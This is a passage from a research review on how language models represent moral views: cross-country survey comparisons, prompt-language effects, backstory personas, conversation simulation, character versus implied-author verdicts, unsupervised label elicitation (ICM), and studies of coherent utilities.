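Size alone didn't help. The largest base model, BLOOM, did no better than chance. Post-trained models often did better, though Llama 3.3 did not. But the researchers couldn't obtain GPT-4o's token probabilities, so they asked it for a number between −1 and 1, and they warn against comparing its scores directly with the others. GPT-4o's advantage may come from its ability to answer a plain question.

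The strongly negative correlations are a reason to suspect the scoring. A model that had learned nothing about morals would have a correlation near zero. Llama 2's correlation of −0.602 means that it tends to rate acts that people accept as worse than acts they condemn. A model of this size is very unlikely to have learned that adultery is more widely accepted than contraception. The same model, GPT-2 Large, also had a correlation of 0.207 on the World Values Survey in Ramezani and Xu's study and 0.007 in this later study. The later study averaged the two sentence openings, one of which had given poor results in the earlier study.

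Both 2025 studies also replaced "don't know" and missing survey answers with 0 before averaging, which is a flaw because the strictest real answer on the scale is 1. By their description, a person who declines to answer counts as stricter than one who says "never justifiable". If the people who answer give an average of 4 and one person in ten declines, the country's average falls to 3.6. Countries where people are reluctant to discuss homosexuality would therefore look more hostile to it than their answers suggest.

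### The language of the prompt

The use of a country's main language in a prompt is another clue about its author, and it should be a strong one if the mixture account is right. Suppose 90% of authors who write in English about divorce in a certain country live elsewhere and call it wrong with probability 0.3, while local authors do so with probability 0.8. For an English prompt, the predicted probability that the model calls divorce wrong is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. If local people write 90% of the text in the country's own language, the predicted probability for a prompt in that language is 0.75.

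Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, tested this idea with 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country. The three multilingual models they used (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R) had no post-training, but they were trained to fill in missing words rather than continue text, so they are not base models in the usual sense. The researchers turned survey questions into statements with a blank, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", translated them by machine, and compared the models' scores for "important" and "unimportant".

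The models gave different answers in different languages. On the World Values Survey, their answers differed significantly for between 42% and 51% of the pairs of countries, depending on the model. But these differences did not match the differences between people's answers. For the questions on ethical values, the correlations with the survey were 0.04, −0.02 and 0.03. With only 13 countries, a modest correlation could easily go undetected, but these are close to zero.

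The three models agreed with one another on ethical values much more closely than they agreed with the survey. Their pairwise correlations were 0.61, 0.79 and 0.47, so the differences between languages are not just noise. The models seem to have learned something other than public opinion that their training texts share. Arora and colleagues suggest that a small and unrepresentative group of people writes each language's Wikipedia, that web text overrepresents people with internet access, and that people may express themselves differently online than in a survey.

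A multilingual model might also carry English moral associations into its other languages. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, tested this in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. They found a direction in each model's internal representations that separates good actions from bad ones, and scored other actions by their position along it. This mostly failed with purely pretrained models, so their main results come from models they trained further on pairs of sentences in which one may follow from or contradict the other.

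The moral scores for German and Chinese correlated with those for English at 0.89 and 0.91 when each language had its own model, and at 0.95 and 0.94 in one multilingual model. Hämmerl and colleagues take the increase as a possible sign of English interference. The evidence is mixed, because in the multilingual model the correlation with English stayed at 0.86 for Arabic and fell slightly for Czech.

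More recent studies compare naming the country with changing the language, mostly in post-trained models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that writing in the user's native language shifted Claude further towards collectivist values than naming the user's country in English. Gemini tended to move the other way, towards personal autonomy. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) tested cultural knowledge rather than moral verdicts, and found that naming the culture in English led to more stereotyped answers than using the local language. Changing the language also can't distinguish countries that share one. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) could compare Algeria and Saudi Arabia cleanly because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.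 Every model in that study estimated less variation between societies than the survey measured. The study's prompts asked models to predict the average answer, which suits post-trained models better than base models.

### Why the models fall short

Base models would do poorly if they had never learned the outlooks of many countries, if authors writing in English dominated the prior, or if the prompts failed to bring out what the models had learned.

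Poor prompts explain much of the mismatch between models and surveys. Replacing "In Brazil" with "People in Brazil believe" reversed the result for GPT-2 Medium, though the new wording can't have changed the model's moral knowledge. The weak correlations for BLOOM and GPT-NeoX are therefore little evidence that those models lack the moral outlooks of different countries.

A skewed prior is also very likely. Very little of GPT-2's training text was in languages other than English, and only about 7% of GPT-3's was. The better results for rich Western countries and a similar pattern in post-trained models fit this explanation. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the default values of five GPT models were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In later versions, naming a country improved the match for 71–81% of countries but did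 not remove the default.

However, the Western gap may have other causes. After Ramezani and Xu fine-tuned GPT-2 on balanced samples from every country, its scores improved for all groups of countries, but the gap remained. The remaining gap could come from pretraining or from the survey. In a country where people condemn nearly all of the 19 acts, the averages lie close together, so small errors by the model change their order and lower the correlation. The same errors matter less in a country that accepts some acts and condemns others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) also cites a warning by Alemán and Woods that the World Values Survey's value scales are not comparable across countries outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

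It is still unclear whether base models lack some outlooks altogether, because these prompts name a country but hardly identify a speaker. "In Egypt, getting a divorce is wrong" could come from an Egyptian, but also from a travel guide, a human rights report or an American student's essay. Ramezani and Xu acknowledge that they can't tell whether their models learned a country's norms from its own people or from English-speaking outsiders. A model with a single set of values could score well on such sentences if it knew enough about other countries.

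A better test would have a resident speak in the first person, in English and in the local language, with several clues to where they live. Researchers could then compare countries separately for each act, so that a model couldn't score well just by ranking theft as worse than divorce. As in the family-shop example, if the verdicts kept moving towards the resident's likely view as clues were added, that would suggest a skewed prior rather than a missing outlook.

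## Experiments with life stories, writing samples and fictional characters

The prompts in the cross-country studies gave almost no information about the speaker beyond a place. Other researchers have given base models much more, such as a life story, an excerpt from someone's own conversation, or a character in a scene. If a base model's output averages over the authors who could have written the text so far, these details should bring its answers closer to one person's than a label can.

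### Why two runs with one label can disagree

If 60 of every 100 conservatives think it is wrong to leave the family shop for a competitor, a model that has learned this should answer "wrong" in 60% of runs after "As a conservative". Two runs will then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). By Kang and colleagues' argument, neither answer is mistaken, because both speakers fit the label. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be in error.

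As descriptions of a speaker get longer, repeated runs of the same description should agree more often. If the speaker has mentioned taking over his father's shop, and 90% of conservatives with that history condemn leaving, two runs will disagree only 18% of the time. Answers across descriptions of many different conservatives should still be as divided as real conservatives are.

### Life stories matched to survey respondents

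Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, used language models to write about 10,000 life stories. They prompted the models with "Tell me about yourself" and sampled the answers at a temperature of 1. They kept the question plain because academic wording tends to produce more educated narrators. In one story, a narrator in their sixties remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk, and a mother who could not resist roses at 29 cents a stem. The narrator would rather have had bread and milk but did not dare protest. A list of traits would not include that memory, which is a clue to how this person weighs a parent's wishes against their own.

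A story like this rarely states every trait that a survey records. Moon and colleagues therefore put the survey's demographic questions to the model many times with the story as context, which gave a probability for each trait. They then scored how well story $j$ fits survey respondent $i$ by multiplying the probabilities of that respondent's real traits:

$$w(h_i, v_j)=\prod_{l=1}^{k}P(d_{jl}=t_{il})$$

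Here $t_{il}$ is the respondent's $l$-th trait and $d_{jl}$ is the same trait of the story's narrator. If the respondent is a Republican woman over 65, and the model gives the narrator a 0.9 probability of being a woman, 0.7 of being over 65 and 0.5 of being a Republican, the fit is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. Greedy matching gives each respondent the best-fitting story, even if several respondents share it. A stricter version uses each story at most once.

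The researchers then added the respondent's real traits to the matched story, so the experiment compares the traits alone with the traits plus a life story. They tested two base models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, on six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys. The table gives Llama's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, where lower is better.

| Description in the prompt | Biomedical and food issues | Political attitudes | AI and human enhancement |
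|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography listing traits | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Traits as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Life story, greedy matching | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

The life stories came closest on all three surveys, but they reduced the distance by only 3% to 10% compared with the better of the two labels. The remaining distance was three to four times that between two halves of the human sample. With Mixtral, the same kind of story did worse than the short biography on the political and AI surveys. Moon and colleagues report gains of up to 18% in matching the answers and 27% in matching the correlations between them. These figures match their comparison of greedy with random matching, so they don't measure the advantage of a story over a label.

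When the researchers attached a respondent's traits to a randomly chosen story, Llama's distance on the first survey was 0.270, worse than with either label alone. The story therefore has to belong to a plausible member of the group to help. Extra text alone isn't enough, though it might explain the result in Santurkar and colleagues' study, where an added instruction improved davinci's scores.

One weakness is that the model estimates who the narrator is. If it associates churchgoing too strongly with Republicans, the stories matched to Republicans will contain too many churchgoers, which will carry the stereotype into the survey answers. The stories also fitted some respondents better than others. On the first survey, Llama's distance was 0.200 for respondents under 50 and 0.303 for those over 64.

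Few of the questions called for a moral judgment. One of the closest was whether a decline in the share of Americans who belong to an organized religion is good or bad for society. *Anamnesis* (2026) turns the method into an open-source platform where researchers can run any set of questions on a matched sample of life stories, so a study of moral verdicts would now be fairly easy to run.

### How partisans misjudge one another

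Outsiders can guess how members of a group will answer many survey questions. A Democrat who knows Republicans only from the news can say roughly what they think about taxes. A model could therefore do well on such questions by drawing on what outsiders write about a group. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that members answer differently from how outsiders expect. They chose questions about how partisans see each other, because partisans make characteristic mistakes about each other.

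They generated the life stories as interviews, in which a base model answered up to ten open questions from an American oral history project with its earlier answers still in the prompt. Base models often contradict themselves or drift into unrelated text when they write at length. A narrator born and raised in California might later claim to have always lived in another state, or the story might turn into computer code or a sound credit. The researchers therefore had a post-trained model reject contradictory or incoherent answers, and sampled new ones. They told this model not to judge the content otherwise, and it did not rewrite anything. They produced about 40,000 stories, averaging 2,500 tokens, and matched them to survey respondents as in the 2024 study.

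The first test used a 2022 Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits including morality, intelligence and open-mindedness. The hostility gap is how much more favourably a party's own members rate it than its opponents do. The table shows the gap for five base models, first for Democrats and then for Republicans. The label column uses whichever of three label formats came closest to the human figure.

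| Base model | Label | Life story from one question | Life story from an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.44 / 0.42 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 1.02 / 1.07 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 1.26 / 1.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.30 / 0.38 | 0.38 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 1.02 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.52 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.70 / 0.94 |
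| Human respondents | 1.63 / 1.61 | | |

The models reproduced between 18% and 42% of the human gap when prompted with labels, and between 43% and 82% when prompted with interviews. Much of the shortfall with labels therefore came from how little information they gave. If it had come from the model's own values influencing its judgments for every speaker, adding information would not have reduced it. The remaining shortfall could come from the model's own values, or could disappear with still more information.

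Kang and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the gap divided by the spread of the answers, so dividing the gap by d gives the spread. For the Democratic figures, the spread is 0.74 for humans and between 0.70 and 1.02 for the base models with interviews. Kang and colleagues also gave the stories to GPT-4o, which is post-trained, and had it reason about each persona before answering. Its gap of 1.26 was as close to the human gap as the best base model's, but its spread was only 0.35. GPT-4o's partisans disliked each other by about the right amount on average, but their answers varied too little.

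The second test, from a study by Braley and colleagues, asked whether members of each party would break democratic rules to help their side. The results were less clear. Qwen2 was already close to the human figures with labels, and interviews improved it only slightly. Llama 3.1 produced less than half of the human gap with every kind of prompt. For Mixtral's Republicans, the shorter life stories worked better than the interviews.

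The third test asked partisans how the other party rates them. People tend to believe that the other side sees them in more extreme terms than it does. With labels, Llama 3.1 reversed this pattern, and its personas expected kinder ratings than their opponents actually gave. Interviews corrected the direction, with a gap of 1.01 for Republicans against 1.18 in the human data. For Qwen2.5, the Republican gap was 4.50 when the prompt listed the person's traits as questions and answers, 0.73 when it gave the same traits as a short biography, and 1.06 with interviews. Depending on the label format, a researcher could have concluded that the model greatly exaggerates partisan mistrust or that it understates it.

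Additional runs of this third test with Mistral Small suggest that longer interviews and more coherent answers both helped. Increasing the number of interview questions from one to ten lengthened the average story from 598 to 2,107 words and brought the model's test answers closer to the human ones. Rejecting incoherent interview answers reduced the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. This effect fits the mixture account, since a story whose narrator has two birthplaces is poor evidence for any one author.

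Rating a party's morality is the closest any of these tests comes to a moral verdict, but that is a judgment of people rather than acts. The researchers averaged it with ratings of traits like intelligence. No one has tested whether interviews would bring a base model's verdicts on abortion or euthanasia closer to those of the matching respondents.

### Samples of a person's conversation

Unlike a life story, a stretch of a speaker's own conversation shows them talking. Kang and colleagues used conversation in 2026 to compare seven pairs of base and post-trained models. Each model wrote eight replies to each context from five English-language collections. The full tables leave out the Mistral 7B pair.

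| Collection | Kind of conversation | Contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Two people in an online discussion | 1,024 |
| WildChat | A person and a chatbot | 1,024 |
| LMSYS-Chat | A person and a chatbot | 1,024 |
| MultiWOZ | Two people, one booking restaurants and trips | 807 |
| DialOp | Two people planning an itinerary | 306 |

The first measure is perplexity, which turns the training penalty into a more intuitive number. For a reply of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ in context $c$,

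$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers calculated the perplexity of the human reply and of one of the model's own replies. If the model has learned the distribution of human replies, the two values should be about equal.

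The second measure, MAUVE, compares whole collections of replies. Software turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, and groups similar replies into clusters. Let $P$ be the shares of human replies in the clusters and $Q$ the shares of model replies. For every blend $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, MAUVE plots the point

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

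where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $c$ is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and 1 means that the two collections are indistinguishable. A model that writes only the safest human-like replies loses points because it misses the rest of $P$, and a model that writes things people never say loses points because $Q$ has weight where $P$ has little.

The remaining measures compare the eight replies a model gives to the same context. Self-BLEU counts shared word sequences and Self-BERTScore compares meanings, so a lower score on either means more variety. The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct replies, from 1 if all are identical to 8 if they have nothing in common. The table gives the Reddit results for the three larger pairs.

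| Model | Perplexity, human reply | Perplexity, own reply | MAUVE | Self-BLEU | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 6.3 |
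| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 3.3 |

The base models' replies were more varied and much closer to the human ones. Post-trained Qwen3 gave its own replies a perplexity of 3.3 and the human replies 86, so its predictions of what a user would say were very confident and usually wrong. On Reddit, all six base models gave their own replies a clearly higher perplexity than the human ones, although Kang and colleagues describe the two perplexities as near parity. The base models therefore probably produce somewhat too much variety, which is the opposite of stereotyping. The diversity scores can't test this because each context has only one human reply, so there is no human diversity score to compare them with.

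Base models did not always resemble humans more closely than post-trained models did. On MultiWOZ, the post-trained Qwen2.5 14B had a MAUVE score of 0.75, against 0.71 for its base version, and its mix of requests, greetings and thanks was also closer to that of human customers. However, the order in which the Mistral and Qwen3 base models used these was closer to the human order than that of their post-trained versions. On DialOp, no base model scored above 0.64.

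One DialOp conversation shows how differently base and post-trained models use information about a speaker. The traveller has a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. The other person opens by asking how the traveller is doing. The human traveller and the base model both reply that they are fine and say thanks. The post-trained model says it is in town for the day and would like places with outdoor seating. Across the DialOp conversations, post-trained models expressed three to seven times as many of the listed wishes per message as base models or people did. If they treat moral traits the same way, a post-trained model told that its persona is a devout Catholic may bring up the Church in every answer, which most Catholics would not do.

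Kang and colleagues also tried what they call a tandem model, in which a base model writes several replies and a post-trained model picks one without changing it. On Reddit, this kept most of the variety, with a Vendi score of 5.4 when Mistral Small wrote and Qwen3 chose. The design would be risky in a study of moral verdicts. If the base model wrote six replies condemning an act and four excusing it, a selector biased toward lenient replies could choose a lenient one every time. The verdicts would then reflect the post-trained model's bias, even though the base model wrote every word.

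These five collections test whether a model talks like a person, not what moral judgments it makes. A model with almost any moral views could get a high MAUVE score on restaurant-booking conversations. The experiments also compare different kinds of model on the same conversation and don't vary how much of a speaker's conversation the model sees. They support the premise that base models learn a broad distribution of speakers, but don't show whether that distribution is also broad in moral outlook.

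### Characters who choose and characters who judge

Marks and colleagues sampled a story from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 base model in which David puts his own ambitions before his friend Linda and writes her a lukewarm reference. The story shows that a base model can write such a character, but a single continuation doesn't show how often the model would have David betray his friend. It also contains no moral judgment of the betrayal. A base model that leaned towards loyalty would write generous references more often than human authors do in similar stories. Testing that would take several hundred continuations and a comparable set of human stories.

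No published experiments seem to measure the moral verdicts of named or invented characters in base models. The closest study, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), tested personal values. It instructed 21 models, including base versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi and Qwen, to play 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, with prompts such as "You are Gandalf". Each model first had a short conversation about a joke, a poem, grammar, history or chess, with a second copy of itself as the user. It then answered a questionnaire that measures how much a person values ten things, such as benevolence, tradition and power.

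Kovač and colleagues then checked whether ranking the characters by how strongly they held a value gave the same order across topics. If Gandalf values benevolence more than another character does after a chat about chess, he should still do so after a joke. A correlation of 1 would mean the order never changed. The highest correlation was 0.43, for the post-trained Mixtral, and the best base model, Qwen 72B, reached 0.24. The Llama 2 and Phi models did worse. The order became less stable as conversations grew longer.

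This instability is a problem for anyone who hopes to study characters by naming them. A request for a joke gives the model no new information about Gandalf, so on the mixture account it should hardly change his values. The format may be part of the cause, since a base model has probably seen few documents in which someone addresses Gandalf in the second person and then gives him a questionnaire. The instability also gives little support to the rival view, because a single value system that leaked into every character would make their answers more alike but not less stable. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found a different problem in chat models, which play characters less convincingly the more wicked those characters are.

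### The character's verdict and the author's

Even a stable character would leave a problem of interpretation. Consider an invented passage:

*Pascoe had not paid his nephew since the spring. "A boy who leaves his family's shop for the man across the street," he said, pouring himself the last of the wine, "has done wrong." The boy's mother looked at her hands. Nobody else at the table had eaten meat that week.*

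Pascoe condemns the boy. The narrator offers no opinion, but the unpaid wages, the wine and the meat encourage the reader to side with the boy. The outlook a text suggests in this way belongs to its implied author, who may disagree with every character.

Suppose a researcher cuts the passage off just before "wrong", and the model gives that word a high probability. "The model says that leaving is wrong" could then mean that the model predicts Pascoe would condemn the boy, that it predicts the novelist would, or that it has a single latent value system that condemns him whoever is speaking. The experiment measured only the first. The second is probably false here, and Pascoe's opinion is no evidence for the third.

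The implied author's verdict can also change while the character's stays the same. Suppose that before the passage begins, the novelist is equally likely to admire or dislike Pascoe. A novelist who admires him would call the boy's departure wrong with probability 0.9, and one who dislikes him with probability 0.1, so the author's verdict is "wrong" with probability 0.5. If the details about wages, wine and meat are together four times as likely to come from a novelist who dislikes Pascoe, the probability of dislike rises to 0.8, and the probability that the author's verdict is "wrong" falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Pascoe's probability of saying "wrong" could remain 0.95.

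Marks and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity about facts. If a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake, may believe it too, or may be using the line for some other purpose, such as hiding a message in the digits. Pascoe's verdict could have the same kinds of explanation. The novelist may want readers to reject it, may share it, or may need a quarrel that drives the boy out of the house in the next chapter. The verdict alone is not enough to decide between these explanations, but the surrounding text helps.

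An experiment could separate the character's verdict from the implied author's by varying them independently. Each scene would have two versions, one in which a sympathetic character condemns the act and one in which a villain does. The surrounding details would support the character in half the scenes and undermine him in the rest. The researcher would measure the character's verdict at the end of his line, and the implied author's in a sentence added afterwards, such as "The novelist plainly thinks that the boy was". If the model had values of its own that influenced its characters, it would soften the verdict of every character who disagreed with those values, whatever the surrounding details.

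The author's verdict is harder to interpret. Most published novelists disapprove of cruelty and theft, so a base model whose stories usually end badly for the villain may be reproducing their habits. The genre test described earlier would help, since crime fiction told by the criminal treats theft differently than a children's book does.

First-person life stories mostly avoid the problem of separating a character's judgment from the author's, because the person telling the story is also the one judging. But novelists can write in the first person as narrators they despise, and base models are trained on those novels too.

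## Evidence for one shared moral outlook

Researchers who change the speaker are looking for differences, so they can miss whatever stays the same. Other researchers have looked for a constant outlook directly. Some had base models label moral questions without human guidance, and the labels agreed closely with people's. Others found that the choices of large chat models fit a single ranking of outcomes. These results are the best support for a single latent value system, or at least for a common core of verdicts that nearly all speakers share.

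### Labels that predict one another

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The researcher supplies a list of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and the algorithm marks each one true or false. Nobody tells it which labels are right. It looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

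$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)-\mathcal{I}(D),\qquad \mathcal{P}_\theta(D)=\sum_{i}\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

For each claim $x_i$, the base model reads all the other claims with their labels as solved examples, and $P_\theta$ is the probability it then gives to the label $y_i$. Wen and colleagues call the sum $\mathcal{P}_\theta$ mutual predictability. $\mathcal{I}$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between $\mathcal{P}_\theta$ and $\mathcal{I}$. Without $\mathcal{I}$, the search can label every claim true, because a long run of "true" makes the next "true" easy to predict.

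Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. Give a few claims (usually eight) random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically tied to a claim with a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the best pair.
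5. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep the set anyway with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2.

Because the algorithm can revisit old labels and sometimes accepts a worse set, it can recover from a poor start.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, so there are four possible sets of labels. Two sets favour honest behaviour in one pair and dishonest behaviour in the other, so their labels predict one another badly. The other two sets contain no contradiction. One favours honesty and correct code, and the other favours lying and cheating. The first scores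 higher only because the model assigns it a higher probability, given what it has learned about the word "harmless".

### Four base models on three benchmarks

Alizadeh and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B on samples from two collections of human moral judgments. The Commonsense Norm Bank combines about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. ETHICS contains more than 130,000 short scenarios, and the study used items on commonsense morality, duty, justice and utilitarianism.

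On the Norm Bank, the ICM labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. When the researchers asked the base models directly for a label, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance and Llama 3.1 70B reached about 75%. The chat versions did better than these directly prompted base models but worse than ICM.

ICM's gains on ETHICS varied by topic. ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality and from about 58% to 80% on duty and justice, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarianism. Mistral went from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality and from 49% to 60% on utilitarianism. For most tasks, fine-tuning the models on their own ICM labels worked about as well as fine-tuning them on human labels.

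The search began with random labels, and the model's own predictions led it to labels that match those of human annotators. This is strong evidence that base models learn an organised picture of ordinary morality before any post-training, because a network with only scattered associations between acts and moral words would be unlikely to produce such a match.

The result on social bias is weaker evidence. The third benchmark combines 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, giving 8,094 pairs such as women and the right to equal pay. A model fails when it does not affirm the right. Base models failed in 11.97% of cases, chat models in 9.85% and ICM in 4.1%. But the correct answer is always "true", so labeling every statement true would produce no failures. The contradiction term is meant to prevent this degenerate solution, but these statements seem to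 include no opposed pairs for it to act on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the algorithm's tendency to assign uniform labels.

Failures were also much rarer for statements that people "should have" a right than for statements that they "have" it. A base model that rejects "poor people have the right to own property" may be predicting an author who is complaining about the world.

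### A second coherent set of labels

ICM shows that one coherent outlook is easy to find in a base model, but not that it is the only one there. Suppose that only parish newsletter writers (60%) and careers bloggers (40%) write about family duty, and that a researcher supplies three claims: that leaving the family shop for a competitor is wrong, that moving an unwilling father into a care home is fine, and that selling a grandfather's house is wrong. Newsletter writers label these true, false and true, and careers bloggers label them the opposite way, each with probability 0.9 per claim.

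| Labels | Author they suit | Probability of each label, given the other two | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | Newsletter | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 | −0.34 |
| False, true, false | Careers blog | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 | −0.36 |
| True, false, false | Neither | 0.58, 0.58, 0.11 | −3.33 |

The newsletter's labels and the careers blog's labels score almost the same, and both score far better than a mixture of the two. With a hundred claims, the difference between the two sets would nearly disappear, because the other 99 labels would be enough to identify the writer. The search's random start would then mostly determine which set it returned.

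*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence differently, as the joint likelihood of the model's behaviours under the pretrained model, and this definition would favour the newsletter more clearly. In this example the newsletter's three labels have a joint probability of 0.44 and the careers blog's have 0.29, a ratio of 60 to 40, so the newsletter would score higher only because there are more newsletters.

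Wen and colleagues started ICM from entirely wrong labels on a benchmark of common misconceptions, using Llama 8B, and accuracy fell only moderately. No other labelling the model can find therefore seems to compete closely with the true one. The same test on moral questions would use acts on which committed liberals and committed conservatives disagree, and start one search from each group's labels. If both searches reached the same labels, that would be real evidence for a single latent value system. Alizadeh and colleagues report no such test.

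Wen and colleagues also show that ICM finds only concepts that are salient to the model. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at predicting that person's choices. A minority's moral outlook could be just as hard for ICM to find, even if a long backstory would get the model to express it.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A common core would explain the moral results as well as a single value system would, and the benchmarks favour acts on which people agree. ETHICS used English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and kept only scenarios on which most of them agreed (four out of five, for example). Its longer stories come from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, and it kept only those with a clear result. The Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS, so the two benchmarks are not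 independent.

On such items the newsletter and the careers blog would give the same labels, and the careers blog's rival set would disappear. All three hypotheses about base models predict high accuracy. ETHICS also came out before any of the four models, so some of its labels may be in their training text. This could be checked for OLMo, whose training text is public.

In the human rights results, ICM reduced failures least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, which are among the subjects that the people who wrote the training text disagree about most. This may mean that ICM helps less on disputed questions.

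### Preferences that grow more coherent with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a stronger claim than Alizadeh and colleagues do: that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled repeated answers. They then fitted a model that gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ depends on the gap between their average utilities, $d=\mu_x-\mu_y$, and on their combined spread, $s$, where $s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$:

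$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(d/s)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utility of $x$ is one point higher than that of $y$ and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting, the more coherent the preferences are.

The fit was better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. Cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. More capable models also had more similar utilities.

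A mixture of authors can have cyclic preferences even when each author's own preferences are coherent. Suppose three equally common authors rank three outcomes: the shop survives, the family stays on speaking terms, and the daughter gets her promotion. The first author ranks them in that order, the second ranks them family, promotion, shop, and the third ranks them promotion, shop, family. Two out of three authors then prefer the shop to the family, the family to the promotion, and the promotion to the shop, which is Condorcet's paradox. A model that reproduced the average of these authors would have the same cycle, so the near absence of cycles is evidence against a mixture of evenly matched outlooks, but not against a mixture whose authors mostly agree.

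Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models for most of their experiments, so the results don't provide direct evidence about base models. The researchers suggest that the models' utilities converge because their pretraining data overlaps. But developers also post-train their assistants towards similar behaviour, and only a comparison of base and chat versions could separate the two causes.

Their appendix also shows that one network can produce more than one ranking of outcomes. They prompted the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B with lines such as "You are Joe Biden" and computed the utilities of each simulated politician. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. When the prompt has no such line, the utilities computed for a chat model may likewise belong to its default character, the Assistant.

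### Choices that move with the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked that the utilities they measured stayed similar when they translated the prompts, added typing errors, relabeled the options or inserted long stretches of unrelated software text. Their critics changed parts of the prompt that matter more to the meaning of the choice.

One of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral middle option. It chose the neutral option every time. When they removed that option, its answers again ranked the countries. These results fit equally well with a model that has no preference but must pick a letter, and with one that has preferences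 but learned in post-training to give the polite neutral answer.

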